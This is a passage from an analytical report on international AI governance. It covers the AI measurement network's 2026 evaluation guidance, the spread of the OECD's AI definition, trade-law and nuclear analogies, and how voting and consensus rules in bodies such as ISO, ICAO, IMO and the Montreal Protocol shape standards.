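- They should state the uncertainty in their results and make test conditions realistic.
- They should consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

The members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

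In July 2026, twenty months after their first meeting, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul. The network's first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, appeared at about the same time. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop, and covers automated evaluations, in which software scores the answers, often with the help of another language model.

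The document is much more specific than the six adjectives of 2024. To make a test reproducible, evaluators should record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. They should also tune prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because a prompt tuned to the final questions can give a misleading score. As a starting point, the members suggest looking at two to five questions first, then using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. These rules address the problem the 2024 exercise revealed.

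But the document covers only a small part of AI testing. It does not tell evaluators how to build new tests or interpret results, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) makes clear. Also out of scope are:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- tests that need specialist experts
- tests of how a model tends to behave
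- studies of whether AI makes people better at a task
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field

The omission of interpretation is striking because the network had made common ways of interpreting tests one of its priorities in 2024. The omission of agents is even more serious, because an agent breaking into other people's systems was one of the incidents that Paul Triolo expected to trigger a US–China notice. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

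Before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage serious risks. The 2026 guidance covers how to measure a model but sets no threshold at which a developer must act.

Some members answered the open questions on their own. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision that a test should inform, and to run light tests first. Singapore's institute described how to build realistic tests of whole systems. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommended sharing as much as possible but withholding dangerous datasets, ways to bypass safeguards, and a large part of any test set that developers might otherwise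 train on. It added that trusted governments could see more than the public. These were individual members' posts, which are easier to produce than a text that all ten members accept.

### Whether the network produced the agreement

Keohane distinguished cooperation, which requires governments to adjust what they do to what others want, from harmony, in which each government's own policy already suits the others. If the ten institutes already tested models in the same way, a common text would only have recorded that harmony.

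The United States may have had little to adjust. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that the preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US institute, and NIST's example was CAISI's draft guide to automated testing, NIST AI 800-2. The July document openly builds on that draft and repeatedly refers evaluators to it for details. NIST did have a reason to claim credit, since it also told readers that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests.

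The network's ten members did more than endorse an American draft. Their text uses "capability elicitation", a term from UK AISI's own protocol, for what the American draft calls "performance optimisation". The advice on dividing up test questions also draws on that protocol, and the members refer to a Singaporean guide for automated scoring and repeated trials. It would be stronger evidence of cooperation if an institute had given up its own method for the common one, but neither NIST's nor UK AISI's account of the talks mentions such a case.

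The agreement may also owe much to the experts' shared training. Researchers had good reasons to report uncertainty and keep tuning questions separate from final questions before any government asked them to. The members also held their talks alongside research conferences. Under Peter Haas's theory, we would expect agreement on these points and slower progress on the questions the members left open, several of which depend on what a government is willing to reveal or which risks it takes most seriously.

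Most plausibly, the members largely agreed on the principles before the network existed, and the network helped them turn those principles into usable instructions. This saved effort, but it is a smaller achievement than getting governments to accept something they had opposed. The process also somewhat resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid, because one member published a draft while the talks continued and the others built on it. The resemblance is loose because NIST was still inviting comments on the draft in February 2026 and the United States had not permanently committed to it.

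The network's survival is better evidence for Keohane's claim that a forum is easier to keep than to build. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the network as a way to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. By 2026 NIST wanted it to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The founding government had changed its aims, yet it stayed and hosted the San Diego meeting. However, staying required very little of the United States, because the network imposed no duties on it.

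### The Hiroshima code and the OECD

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large advanced economies, drew on the staff of an existing organisation, the OECD, for its Hiroshima code. The G7 meets regularly but has no permanent secretariat, and all seven countries belong to the OECD. At its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 began work with the OECD on a code for developers of advanced AI. The OECD's report on generative AI for the G7 appeared that September, and the G7 published the code in October. The code lists eleven voluntary actions, including testing models for risks and reporting incidents. The OECD also developed a reporting framework for the code, which it launched in February 2025. Participating developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, secure their models and respond to incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

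The G7 governments accepted the code more than a year before the reporting framework, so the framework can't have produced it. The OECD's report of September 2023 may have made agreement easier, but the seven governments also had similar interests and already met every year, and they needed only about five months to agree. They still lacked a practical way to find out whether developers were following the code, and Keohane's theory fits this problem well. The OECD already had staff, procedures and experience in collecting comparable information from many countries, so the G7 did not have to pay to set up a new body.

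The framework's information is limited because developers describe their own practices and can choose not to take part. Published answers make it easier to compare companies' claims, but a government that doubts a claim still has to test the model or ask for the records.

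## How precedents and existing texts narrow what is negotiated

The OECD has supplied AI negotiators with text as well as staff. European Union law and the Council of Europe's AI convention now both include its two-sentence definition of an AI system, with small changes. Reusing an accepted text usually saves time, but it can make agreement harder, particularly if one government could later use the text against another in a legal dispute.

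### Why negotiators converge on an existing text

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Each person could expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better than one o'clock for a meeting. Schelling called such an option a focal point. He thought focal points also settle negotiations where the parties can talk, since each side has to guess how far the other will give way, and a round number, a river or last year's agreement is an obvious place to stop.

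A focal point could help the two countries that have to choose between test protocols A and B. Country 2 values a match on A half as much as a match on B, so it should accept A if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Country 1 will choose A. Country 1 prefers A and needs only a one-third chance that Country 2 will choose it too. An earlier agreement that names protocol A therefore has to be more convincing to Country 2 than to Country 1.

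Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast (1993), in *Ideas, Interests, and Institutions*, used focal points to explain how the European Community built its internal market. Its members could have opened their markets to each other in several ways, all of them better than keeping the barriers. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur just because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The European Commission turned this ruling into a general principle of mutual recognition, under which each member normally admits goods that are legal in another, and the governments built their market programme around it. Garrett and Weingast argued that this principle was not the obvious choice until the court and the Commission had promoted it, which implies that an institution can create a focal point.

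An existing text also determines what happens if the talks fail. Suppose one government wants developers to report AI incidents within 24 hours, another wants 96, and each prefers a deadline closer to its own. If they start from nothing, they could settle anywhere between 24 and 96 hours. If their forum already has a 72-hour deadline that stands unless both agree to change it, the deadline will stay at 72 hours, because any change would make one of them worse off.

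An old deadline of 120 hours affects the result even if both governments want to shorten it. The second government's ideal is 96 hours, so it will refuse anything below 72 because it would rather keep the old text. This shrinks the possible range from 24–96 hours to 72–96, all of which is closer to the second government's ideal than to the first's.

### How the OECD's definition of AI spread

The OECD defined an AI system in its AI Principles of 2019 and revised the definition on 8 November 2023. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, both adopted in 2024, use most of the revised wording.

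| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind of thing** | "machine-based system" | Unchanged | Same | Same |
| **Objectives** | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| **How it works** | Makes predictions and other outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
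| **Outputs** | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| **Effect** | Influences "real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may" instead of "can" |
| **Autonomy** | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Keeps the 2019 wording | As OECD 2023 |
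| **Adaptiveness after deployment** | Absent | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

According to the OECD's *AI system definition update*, the revision covers implicit objectives because people do not always program a system's objectives directly. The word "content" makes clear that the definition includes generative AI.

In the EU, the OECD's definition of AI offered a way to settle a dispute over which software to regulate. The European Commission had proposed to cover software built with techniques listed in an annex. Member governments feared this would include ordinary software and wanted to limit the definition to machine learning, logic and knowledge-based approaches, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act institutions debate definition of AI* (2023). The European Parliament instead followed the OECD, as several of its political groups and some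 industry bodies had requested, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine tune their position ahead of a vote*.

The AI Act's final definition of an AI system, quoted in *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, puts autonomy in the main sentence, making it part of the test a system has to meet. The OECD's text instead has a separate sentence describing how AI systems differ in autonomy.

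The EU and OECD texts may have influenced each other. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 already referred to "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", five months before the OECD adopted those words. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, so the same governments were working on both texts.

The Council of Europe's drafts are stronger evidence that a new text can change a negotiation. Its *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) contained a completely different definition, which the committee's chair had proposed and the members had not yet discussed. It covered any algorithmic system that used statistical or other mathematical methods and either generated content or assisted or replaced human decision-making. On 18 December, forty days after the OECD's revision, the Council of Europe (2023) published a new draft with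 the OECD's wording, except that "can" became "may".

Adopting the OECD's definition of AI narrowed the treaty's scope. A spreadsheet that ranks benefit claims by a fixed formula could have counted as AI under the July draft, because it uses mathematics to assist a decision. It probably does not count under the later draft, because officials wrote the formula and the spreadsheet infers nothing. The Council of Europe (2024) said in its explanatory report that it chose the OECD's text because of the quality of the experts' work and the need for common terms across countries.

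The negotiators mostly came from governments that had already accepted those terms. When *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty, was published, the non-European signatories were the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, and only Uruguay was outside the OECD. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe. The definition's spread is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would agree on the same text.

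### What the shared definition left unsettled

Negotiators agreed on the definition but still disagreed about whom the convention would bind. The December draft had one version of the definition but three versions of the article on scope. Under one, the convention would apply in full only to public authorities and those acting for them, and governments would merely take "appropriate steps" towards applying it to private companies. The draft also contained several competing exemptions for national security.

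The final convention lets each government either apply the principles to private companies or take other appropriate measures, as long as it declares its choice. Activities to protect national security are exempt. The shared definition spared the negotiators an argument about vocabulary, but on the more consequential question of who must comply, they reached a compromise that allows very different rules.

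The drafters also excluded national defence altogether, borrowing language from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's work. This was a quick solution, but a government worried about military AI has to raise it elsewhere.

The European Commission also had to explain the definition that the EU had copied. The definition determines which systems the AI Act's prohibitions cover, and a company that breaks these can face a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published after a public consultation, are meant to help companies work out whether they have an AI system. The Council of Europe allows parties to make its definition more specific in their own law, as long as they don't limit its scope. Two countries can therefore use the same definition and still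 disagree about whether it covers a particular product.

Existing laws seem to have made training computation the usual unit for thresholds without making any figure a focal point, at least among the researchers and campaigners whose proposals are reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). These proposals would regulate a model if its developer used more than a certain amount of computation to train it. The paper cites as precedents the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The four treaty proposals that give a number for their first threshold put it at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest.

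### Food standards after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, has written international food standards since the 1960s, including limits on veterinary drug residues in meat. For three decades, a government that disliked a Codex standard could let it be adopted and ignore it at home.

That changed in January 1995 with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health presumes a government's rules legal if they conform to Codex standards. A government that wants stricter rules needs a scientific justification, and any other member can challenge those rules before a WTO panel. Codex standards were still voluntary in name, but a country could now lose a trade dispute partly because its rules departed from one.

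The votes on growth hormones in cattle showed how much the stakes had risen. American farmers used the hormones widely, while the European Community had banned them in the 1980s and kept out beef from treated animals. In 1991, Codex members voted down standards that would have permitted the hormones. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, they adopted such standards by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions.

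The United States brought a WTO case the following year. The panel held that it did not matter how narrow the majority had been. On appeal, the WTO's judges ruled in 1998 that a government does not have to conform to Codex, but that the European ban lacked the risk assessment the agreement requires. Arbitrators later allowed the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year, but the EU kept its ban.

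A similar fight followed over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner. The expert committee that advises Codex had judged small residues safe, and the United States and Brazil wanted a standard. The EU and China, which banned the drug, opposed it. After several years of deadlock, Codex members adopted limits in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67. The EU and China kept their bans.

Linking Codex standards to trade law gives governments more reason to fight over them. Suppose public anger over dropping a ban would do a government 5 units of harm. Without the link, the government can keep its ban without penalty even after Codex adopts a standard, so it has little reason to oppose the text. If the link exposes it to trade disputes that would do 3 units of harm, the government will still keep the ban, since 3 is less than 5, but stopping the standard is now worth 3. A government whose farmers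 want to export gains a matching reason to push the standard through.

WTO law explains only part of the conflict. Europe and the United States were already in a trade dispute over hormones in the 1980s, and negotiators were drafting the new trade rules when Codex voted in 1991. Codex still adopted most of its standards without a vote. The close votes came on products that some countries banned and others wanted to export, where a standard would clearly benefit some countries and hurt others.

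### Could trade law do the same to AI standards?

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) describes law as hard when its obligations are binding and precise, and the parties delegate the power to interpret and apply it, for example to a court. Law is softer if it is weaker in any of these respects. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and leaves governments less freedom to decide. Soft law is easier to agree on and easier to change when the facts are uncertain.

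The OECD's definition of AI is part of a non-binding recommendation, but nearly the same wording has legal force in the EU, where regulators and courts apply it. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding, but it leaves governments considerable freedom in how they carry it out. The Codex case is more awkward for negotiators, because a separate treaty gave its standards greater legal force without changing their wording. Anyone who accepts a voluntary AI standard therefore has to consider which laws might later refer to it.

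The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is one existing text that could narrow what is negotiated. It requires governments to base technical regulations for goods on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single European species. A Codex Alimentarius food standard allowed related fish to carry the name with a qualifier, and the WTO's judges held that such a standard can count even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus.

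Who writes an AI standard could matter a great deal under WTO rules. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's judges held that an international standard must come from a body that is open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. ISO/IEC would have a good chance of meeting this condition. The network of AI institutes would probably fail it, because it has only ten members and chooses whom to admit. Its best-practice document may have been easier to write partly because nobody could expect to face it in a trade dispute.

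*Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) recommends ISO as a place to develop AI testing standards because technical discussion is already the norm there. The history of Codex suggests this norm could weaken if trade law gave the standards more force. Suppose an ISO/IEC standard let developers release a model that scored below 60 on a hacking test, and one country insisted on 50. An exporter's government could challenge the stricter limit, so both governments would have a reason to fight over the number while ISO/IEC was still drafting the standard. A standard that only specified how to record results would give them much less to fight about.

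The effect is likely to be weaker than in food. The agreement covers goods, and a company that offers its model over the internet may be selling a service. The agreement also recognises national security as a legitimate aim, which a government could easily invoke to justify a test of a model's hacking ability. And the WTO's appeal body stopped hearing new cases in 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the result by appealing. Trade law might harden standards for AI in cars or medical devices long before it hardens standards for the most advanced models.

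### The nuclear regime as a model

Negotiators can copy existing institutions as well as existing texts. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology, writes safety standards and inspects nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most of the analyses also stress the model's limits.

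In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Inspectors need something to count, and he argues that the chips used to train advanced models are easier to track than nuclear goods. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agency would grow out of the AI institutes and summits, and only countries that followed its rules could import the best chips. Belfield concedes that his argument would be much weaker if developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation or to spread the training across many sites.

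The nuclear analogy is most likely to mislead negotiators about verification. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. There is no equivalent quantity for a model's hacking skill, and test scores depend on how evaluators run the test. Anyone who steals a trained model can also copy it without the chips that produced it. Hatz notes Mauricio Baker's counterargument that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if they focus on hardware. Hardware checks would help governments verify a limit on large training runs, but not determine what a finished model can do.

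Other objections are political. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they have had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to settle the question. Wallin and Reddie would prefer an institution with no history of withdrawals and no initial division between "haves" and "have nots".

Nuclear history is still useful as a warning. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later because both superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Belfield's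 chip agreement would build on existing export controls. China is a target of American controls on AI chips, so it might well see the agreement as another attempt to make American dominance permanent.

Governments can also support an "IAEA for AI" while disagreeing about what it would do. One may want shared safety advice, while another expects inspectors in data centres. The IAEA itself opened in 1957 but began comprehensive inspections in countries without nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Unlike the OECD's definition, the "IAEA for AI" model provides no wording for negotiators to amend, so they may agree on the name and still have to negotiate every power the agency would have.

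Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ. Analysts can use the comparison to describe strategic rivalry precisely, to see what is unlikely to work, and to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The comparison can serve these purposes without governments copying the IAEA.

Negotiators could copy the IAEA's smaller arrangements, as Wallin and Reddie suggest. Besides its system for notifying states of nuclear accidents, the agency runs a database in which governments record thefts, losses and illegal sales of nuclear material so that analysts can look for patterns. A similar database could record malicious uses of AI. Its members would have to agree on what to enter and who may read it, but they would not have to admit inspectors or decide how capable a model may be.

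## How voting, consensus and opt-out rules shape the result

Any AI standard that governments agree on will need frequent updates, because the models it covers keep changing. How quickly members can update it depends partly on whether a government's failure to reply to a proposed amendment counts as consent or refusal, which varies by procedure.

The table compares five procedures, including those of ICAO, the aviation organisation, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

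| Procedure | Who can block a change | Time to take effect | What a dissenter may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC ballot** | More than a third of participating members' votes, or more than a quarter of all votes | Usually 18 to 36 months from the start of a project | Ignore the standard, unless a law or contract requires it |
| **ICAO annexes** | 13 of the 36 Council members; after adoption, a majority of all member states | About two years from the first proposal | File a "difference" and keep its own rule |
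| **IMO tacit acceptance** | More than a third of the votes in committee; after adoption, more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage | At least 18 months after the parties receive the text | Object and remain unbound, or postpone for a year |
| **Montreal Protocol adjustments** | More than a third of the votes, or half the votes of either developing or other countries | Normally six months after formal notice | Comply or leave the treaty |
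| **Informal consensus** | Any member that keeps objecting | As soon as members agree | Ignore the text |

### Ballots and filed differences

In ISO/IEC, national standards bodies have twelve weeks to vote on a full draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count.

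The second condition is often harder to meet. If thirty participating members vote and ten of them oppose the draft, two-thirds are in favour, but the draft fails because a third of all votes are negative. If ten other national bodies also vote yes, the negative share falls to a quarter and the draft passes.

Committees try to settle objections before the ballot. Under ISO's definition of consensus, which Farrell and Simcoe quote, no major interest group may still oppose the draft on a substantive point. A committee can therefore overrule a lone objector, but cannot easily overrule a whole industry. Reaching consensus used to be very slow. According to the IEC's annual reports, its standards took 87 months on average in 1991, and by 1999 a fifth of them took less than three years.

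ICAO's 36-member Council makes technical standards for all 193 member states. The standards are annexes to the Chicago Convention, and Article 90 allows the Council to adopt or amend an annex if 24 of its members vote in favour. The change takes effect after three months, or later if the Council prefers, unless at least 97 member states, a majority, register their disapproval.

A government that does not comply with a standard must notify ICAO under Article 38, and has sixty days to do so for an amendment. ICAO tells the other members about the difference, and the government keeps its own rule. Other states don't have to recognise certificates it issues under weaker requirements, and no government can opt out of the rules for flight over the high seas.

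But a government can fall short of a standard without reporting it. The United States began assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992, and ICAO introduced compulsory audits in 1999. ICAO's auditors check whether a state has the laws, inspectors and licensing system needed to apply the standards. Without such audits, a list of reported differences may mainly show which governments admit their shortcomings.

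### Fire rules for ships before and after 1974

Governments tried to improve fire protection on ships under one procedure in 1966 and under another in 1992. On 30 November 1966, IMO's Assembly adopted amendments to the 1960 Safety of Life at Sea convention (SOLAS) in *Resolution A.108 (ES.III)* (1966). Under the convention, as reproduced in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960*, an amendment would take effect twelve months after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it, including two-thirds of the governments on the Maritime Safety Committee.

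The amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention adopted in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973 never took effect. Cowley's table of SOLAS conferences attributes this to "insufficient ratifications". IMO's *Conventions* explains that amending an early convention normally took more acceptances than bringing it into force. The 1960 convention needed only fifteen acceptances to enter into force.

Under the old procedure, governments could declare an amendment so important that any party still refusing it a year after it took effect would cease to be a party. No amendment ever took effect, so no government faced this penalty.

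In 1974 the governments adopted a new convention that incorporated all the stalled amendments. It came into force on 25 May 1980, about thirteen and a half years after the 1966 vote.

The new convention also introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical rules. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* sets out the steps in Article VIII:

1. IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
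2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with at least a third of all parties present.
3. The parties then have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses. The amendment fails only if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone who has not objected.

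On 10 April 1992, the committee adopted fire safety measures for existing passenger ships in IMO's *Resolution MSC.24(60)* (1992). They took effect on 1 October 1994, just under thirty months later.

Suppose a convention has 90 parties, of which 45 accept an amendment in writing, five object and 40 do nothing. The amendment fails under the 1960 rule because it needs 60 acceptances, but passes under the 1974 rule because it would take 31 objections to stop it.

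The slow pace of amendments to IMO's founding convention suggests that formal acceptance was still a serious obstacle after the 1960s, and that governments had not simply become quicker at paperwork. These amendments still need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the members. One adopted in November 1991 took effect seventeen years later, in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention Relating to the Institutionalization*. Another, from November 1993, took nine years, according to i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17 and 19 of the IMO Convention, 1993*. The comparison isn't perfect, because changes to an organisation's internal structure are less urgent than fire safety.

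Tacit acceptance is still slow by the standards of AI. Even with the shortest periods, an amendment takes two years from when the proposal is first circulated. The committee can also choose a later date, and i-law lists changes from May 1998 that took effect only in July 2002.

### Binding members that voted no

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives its members more power over one another. Under Article 2(9) they can "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every party without ratification. Members must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. A government that objects can avoid the new limits only by leaving the treaty, which it can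 do once it has been bound by the treaty's limits for four years, with a year's notice.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both procedures at a meeting in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustment turned planned cuts in the original chemicals into a complete phase-out and took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The amendment added further chemicals and took effect on 10 August 1992, more than twenty-five months after the meeting.

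Governments probably accepted the Montreal Protocol's quick adjustment procedure because it was narrow. They knew which chemicals they might have to give up sooner, and could estimate the cost. An AI treaty could similarly allow members to lower the score limit on a named hacking test from 60 to 50 without ratification. Replacing the test would be a harder case. Chemicals stay the same, but an AI test can become useless within a year or two. If members could replace it by adjustment, they would be giving up much more control than the Montreal Protocol's members did.

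### Consensus when there is money at stake

Members of an informal network, such as that of the AI institutes, can publish a text as soon as they agree, but there is no vote or deadline to force a result if they don't. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works similarly. It requires "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of a working group's active participants, and the group's chair decides whether a draft has it.

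The IETF began in 1986 as a forum mainly for academic and government researchers. By 2001, more than 80% of its participants worked in the private sector. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) used this change to measure how commercial interests affect the time participants take to agree.

Commercially important standards may also be technically harder, so simply comparing commercial and academic working groups would be misleading. Simcoe instead compared standards with other IETF documents, such as experimental ideas and implementation advice. These go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to delay them because they don't specify what to build. If commercial rivalry causes delay, the gap in publication time between standards and other documents should widen as more company employees take part.

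His data covered 3,521 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, and he analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. He measured commercial interest by the share of .com and .net addresses on each group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the other published documents.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved controversial standards to the other track. The delay is therefore well supported, but its length is less certain.

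Standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed about five months longer than other documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer companies in return for support. A company can license a patent or give way on another standard, but a university researcher with only one proposal usually can't.

Companies fought over IETF standards even though these have no legal force. So an AI test method might become harder to agree on once developers have products that depend on it, even if no government requires it. Simcoe also found more delay in areas with many new applications than in the older, more stable parts of the internet. AI evaluation is more like the new applications in this respect.

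### How long a consensus is worth waiting for

In Farrell and Simcoe's model of deadlocked committees, whether it is worth waiting for the better proposal depends on how much each sponsor wants its own to win. Only a proposal's sponsor knows its quality, *q*. If a proposal wins, its sponsor gets *Wq* and the other sponsor gets *Lq*, with *W* larger than *L*. Farrell and Simcoe measure this vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*.

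A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The better proposal therefore wins, but the wait increases with *v*, which measures how much the sponsors care whose proposal wins. If they don't care, *v* is zero and there is no delay.

Now suppose a neutral chair can end the deadlock by choosing at random. Sponsors of poor proposals give up as time passes, so if both sponsors are still holding out, the chair can infer that both proposals are fairly good. Let *q* be the lowest quality that could still be in the contest, and *G*(*q*) the average quality of all proposals at least that good. The chair should keep waiting while *G*(*q*) is greater than (1 + *v*)*q*, and then toss a coin.

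In the earlier choice between test protocols A and B, a match was worth 4 to the winner and 2 to the loser, so *v* is 1. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chair should step in once every sponsor with a quality below one-third would have given up. The table applies the model to this example and shows the average quality of the chosen proposal after deducting the loss from delay.

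| | Winner gets twice as much as loser | Winner gets three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin toss at once** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Wait until one side gives in** | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| **Wait, then let a neutral chair choose** | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| **Ideal: better proposal at once** | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Consensus is slightly better than an immediate coin toss in the first case and worse in the second. A neutral chair improves on both. The model leaves out compromise and side payments, and including them might make consensus look better. It also assumes that willingness to wait depends only on quality, but a large company may hold out longer simply because it can afford to.

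### AI standards in international and European committees

ISO and IEC founded a joint subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. The American and Chinese standards bodies are both participating members. The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and review its performance. Auditors can certify an organisation that meets the requirements.

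The standard includes a list of controls, but an organisation can leave out those it considers unnecessary if it explains why. It also sets no test score above which a developer has to withhold a model. These features may have made it easier for countries with very different AI policies to support the standard. They also allow two certified developers to treat the same dangerous test result differently.

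European standards bodies have a harder task. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, for standards to support the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, missed its deadline at the end of April 2025.

These standards have more serious consequences than an ISO/IEC text. If the Commission accepts one and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. National standards bodies in CEN and CENELEC must adopt a European standard even if they voted against it, and must withdraw any conflicting national standard. Companies and governments therefore have good reasons to argue over the wording.

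Simcoe's results suggest that conflict would delay such a committee, but JTC 21 may also have been slow because it had to write much of its material from scratch. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that existing international standards often define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough.

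In October 2025, six months after the deadline, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small groups of experts would finish several delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could go to publication without a second vote. The first draft, on quality management, entered its enquiry that month, and CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the main standards available in the last quarter of 2026. Dropping the second vote gained time by removing one of the members' chances to object. Farrell and Simcoe's model offers some support for this change, since vested interests are strong. But the second vote would also have helped members catch mistakes made in a hurry.

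### Which procedure suits AI, and whether opt-outs empty a standard

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal examined how governments choose such rules in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They expected uncertainty about the future to make governments want more flexible agreements. But they also expected it to make each government want more control over decisions, because a government can't tell which future change will hurt it.

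Rapid change in AI is a reason to update rules quickly, but it also makes governments nervous about letting others write the updates. Tacit acceptance is a reasonable compromise because a minority can't block a rule for everyone else, but each government can still refuse it. The authors also expected flexibility to decline as membership grows, because renegotiation among many governments takes a lot of time and effort. ICAO reduces this work by leaving amendments to its Council.

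None of the binding procedures can keep up with a technology that changes within months. Even a Montreal adjustment normally takes at least a year, since members need six months' notice of the proposal and the result takes effect six months after formal notification. It would make sense for a treaty to contain only duties that change slowly, such as who has to test a model and who has to see the results. A body like the AI institutes' network could then publish new versions of the tests every few months. However, its members would probably negotiate harder over those versions if each one changed a legal duty, as governments did over Codex food standards.

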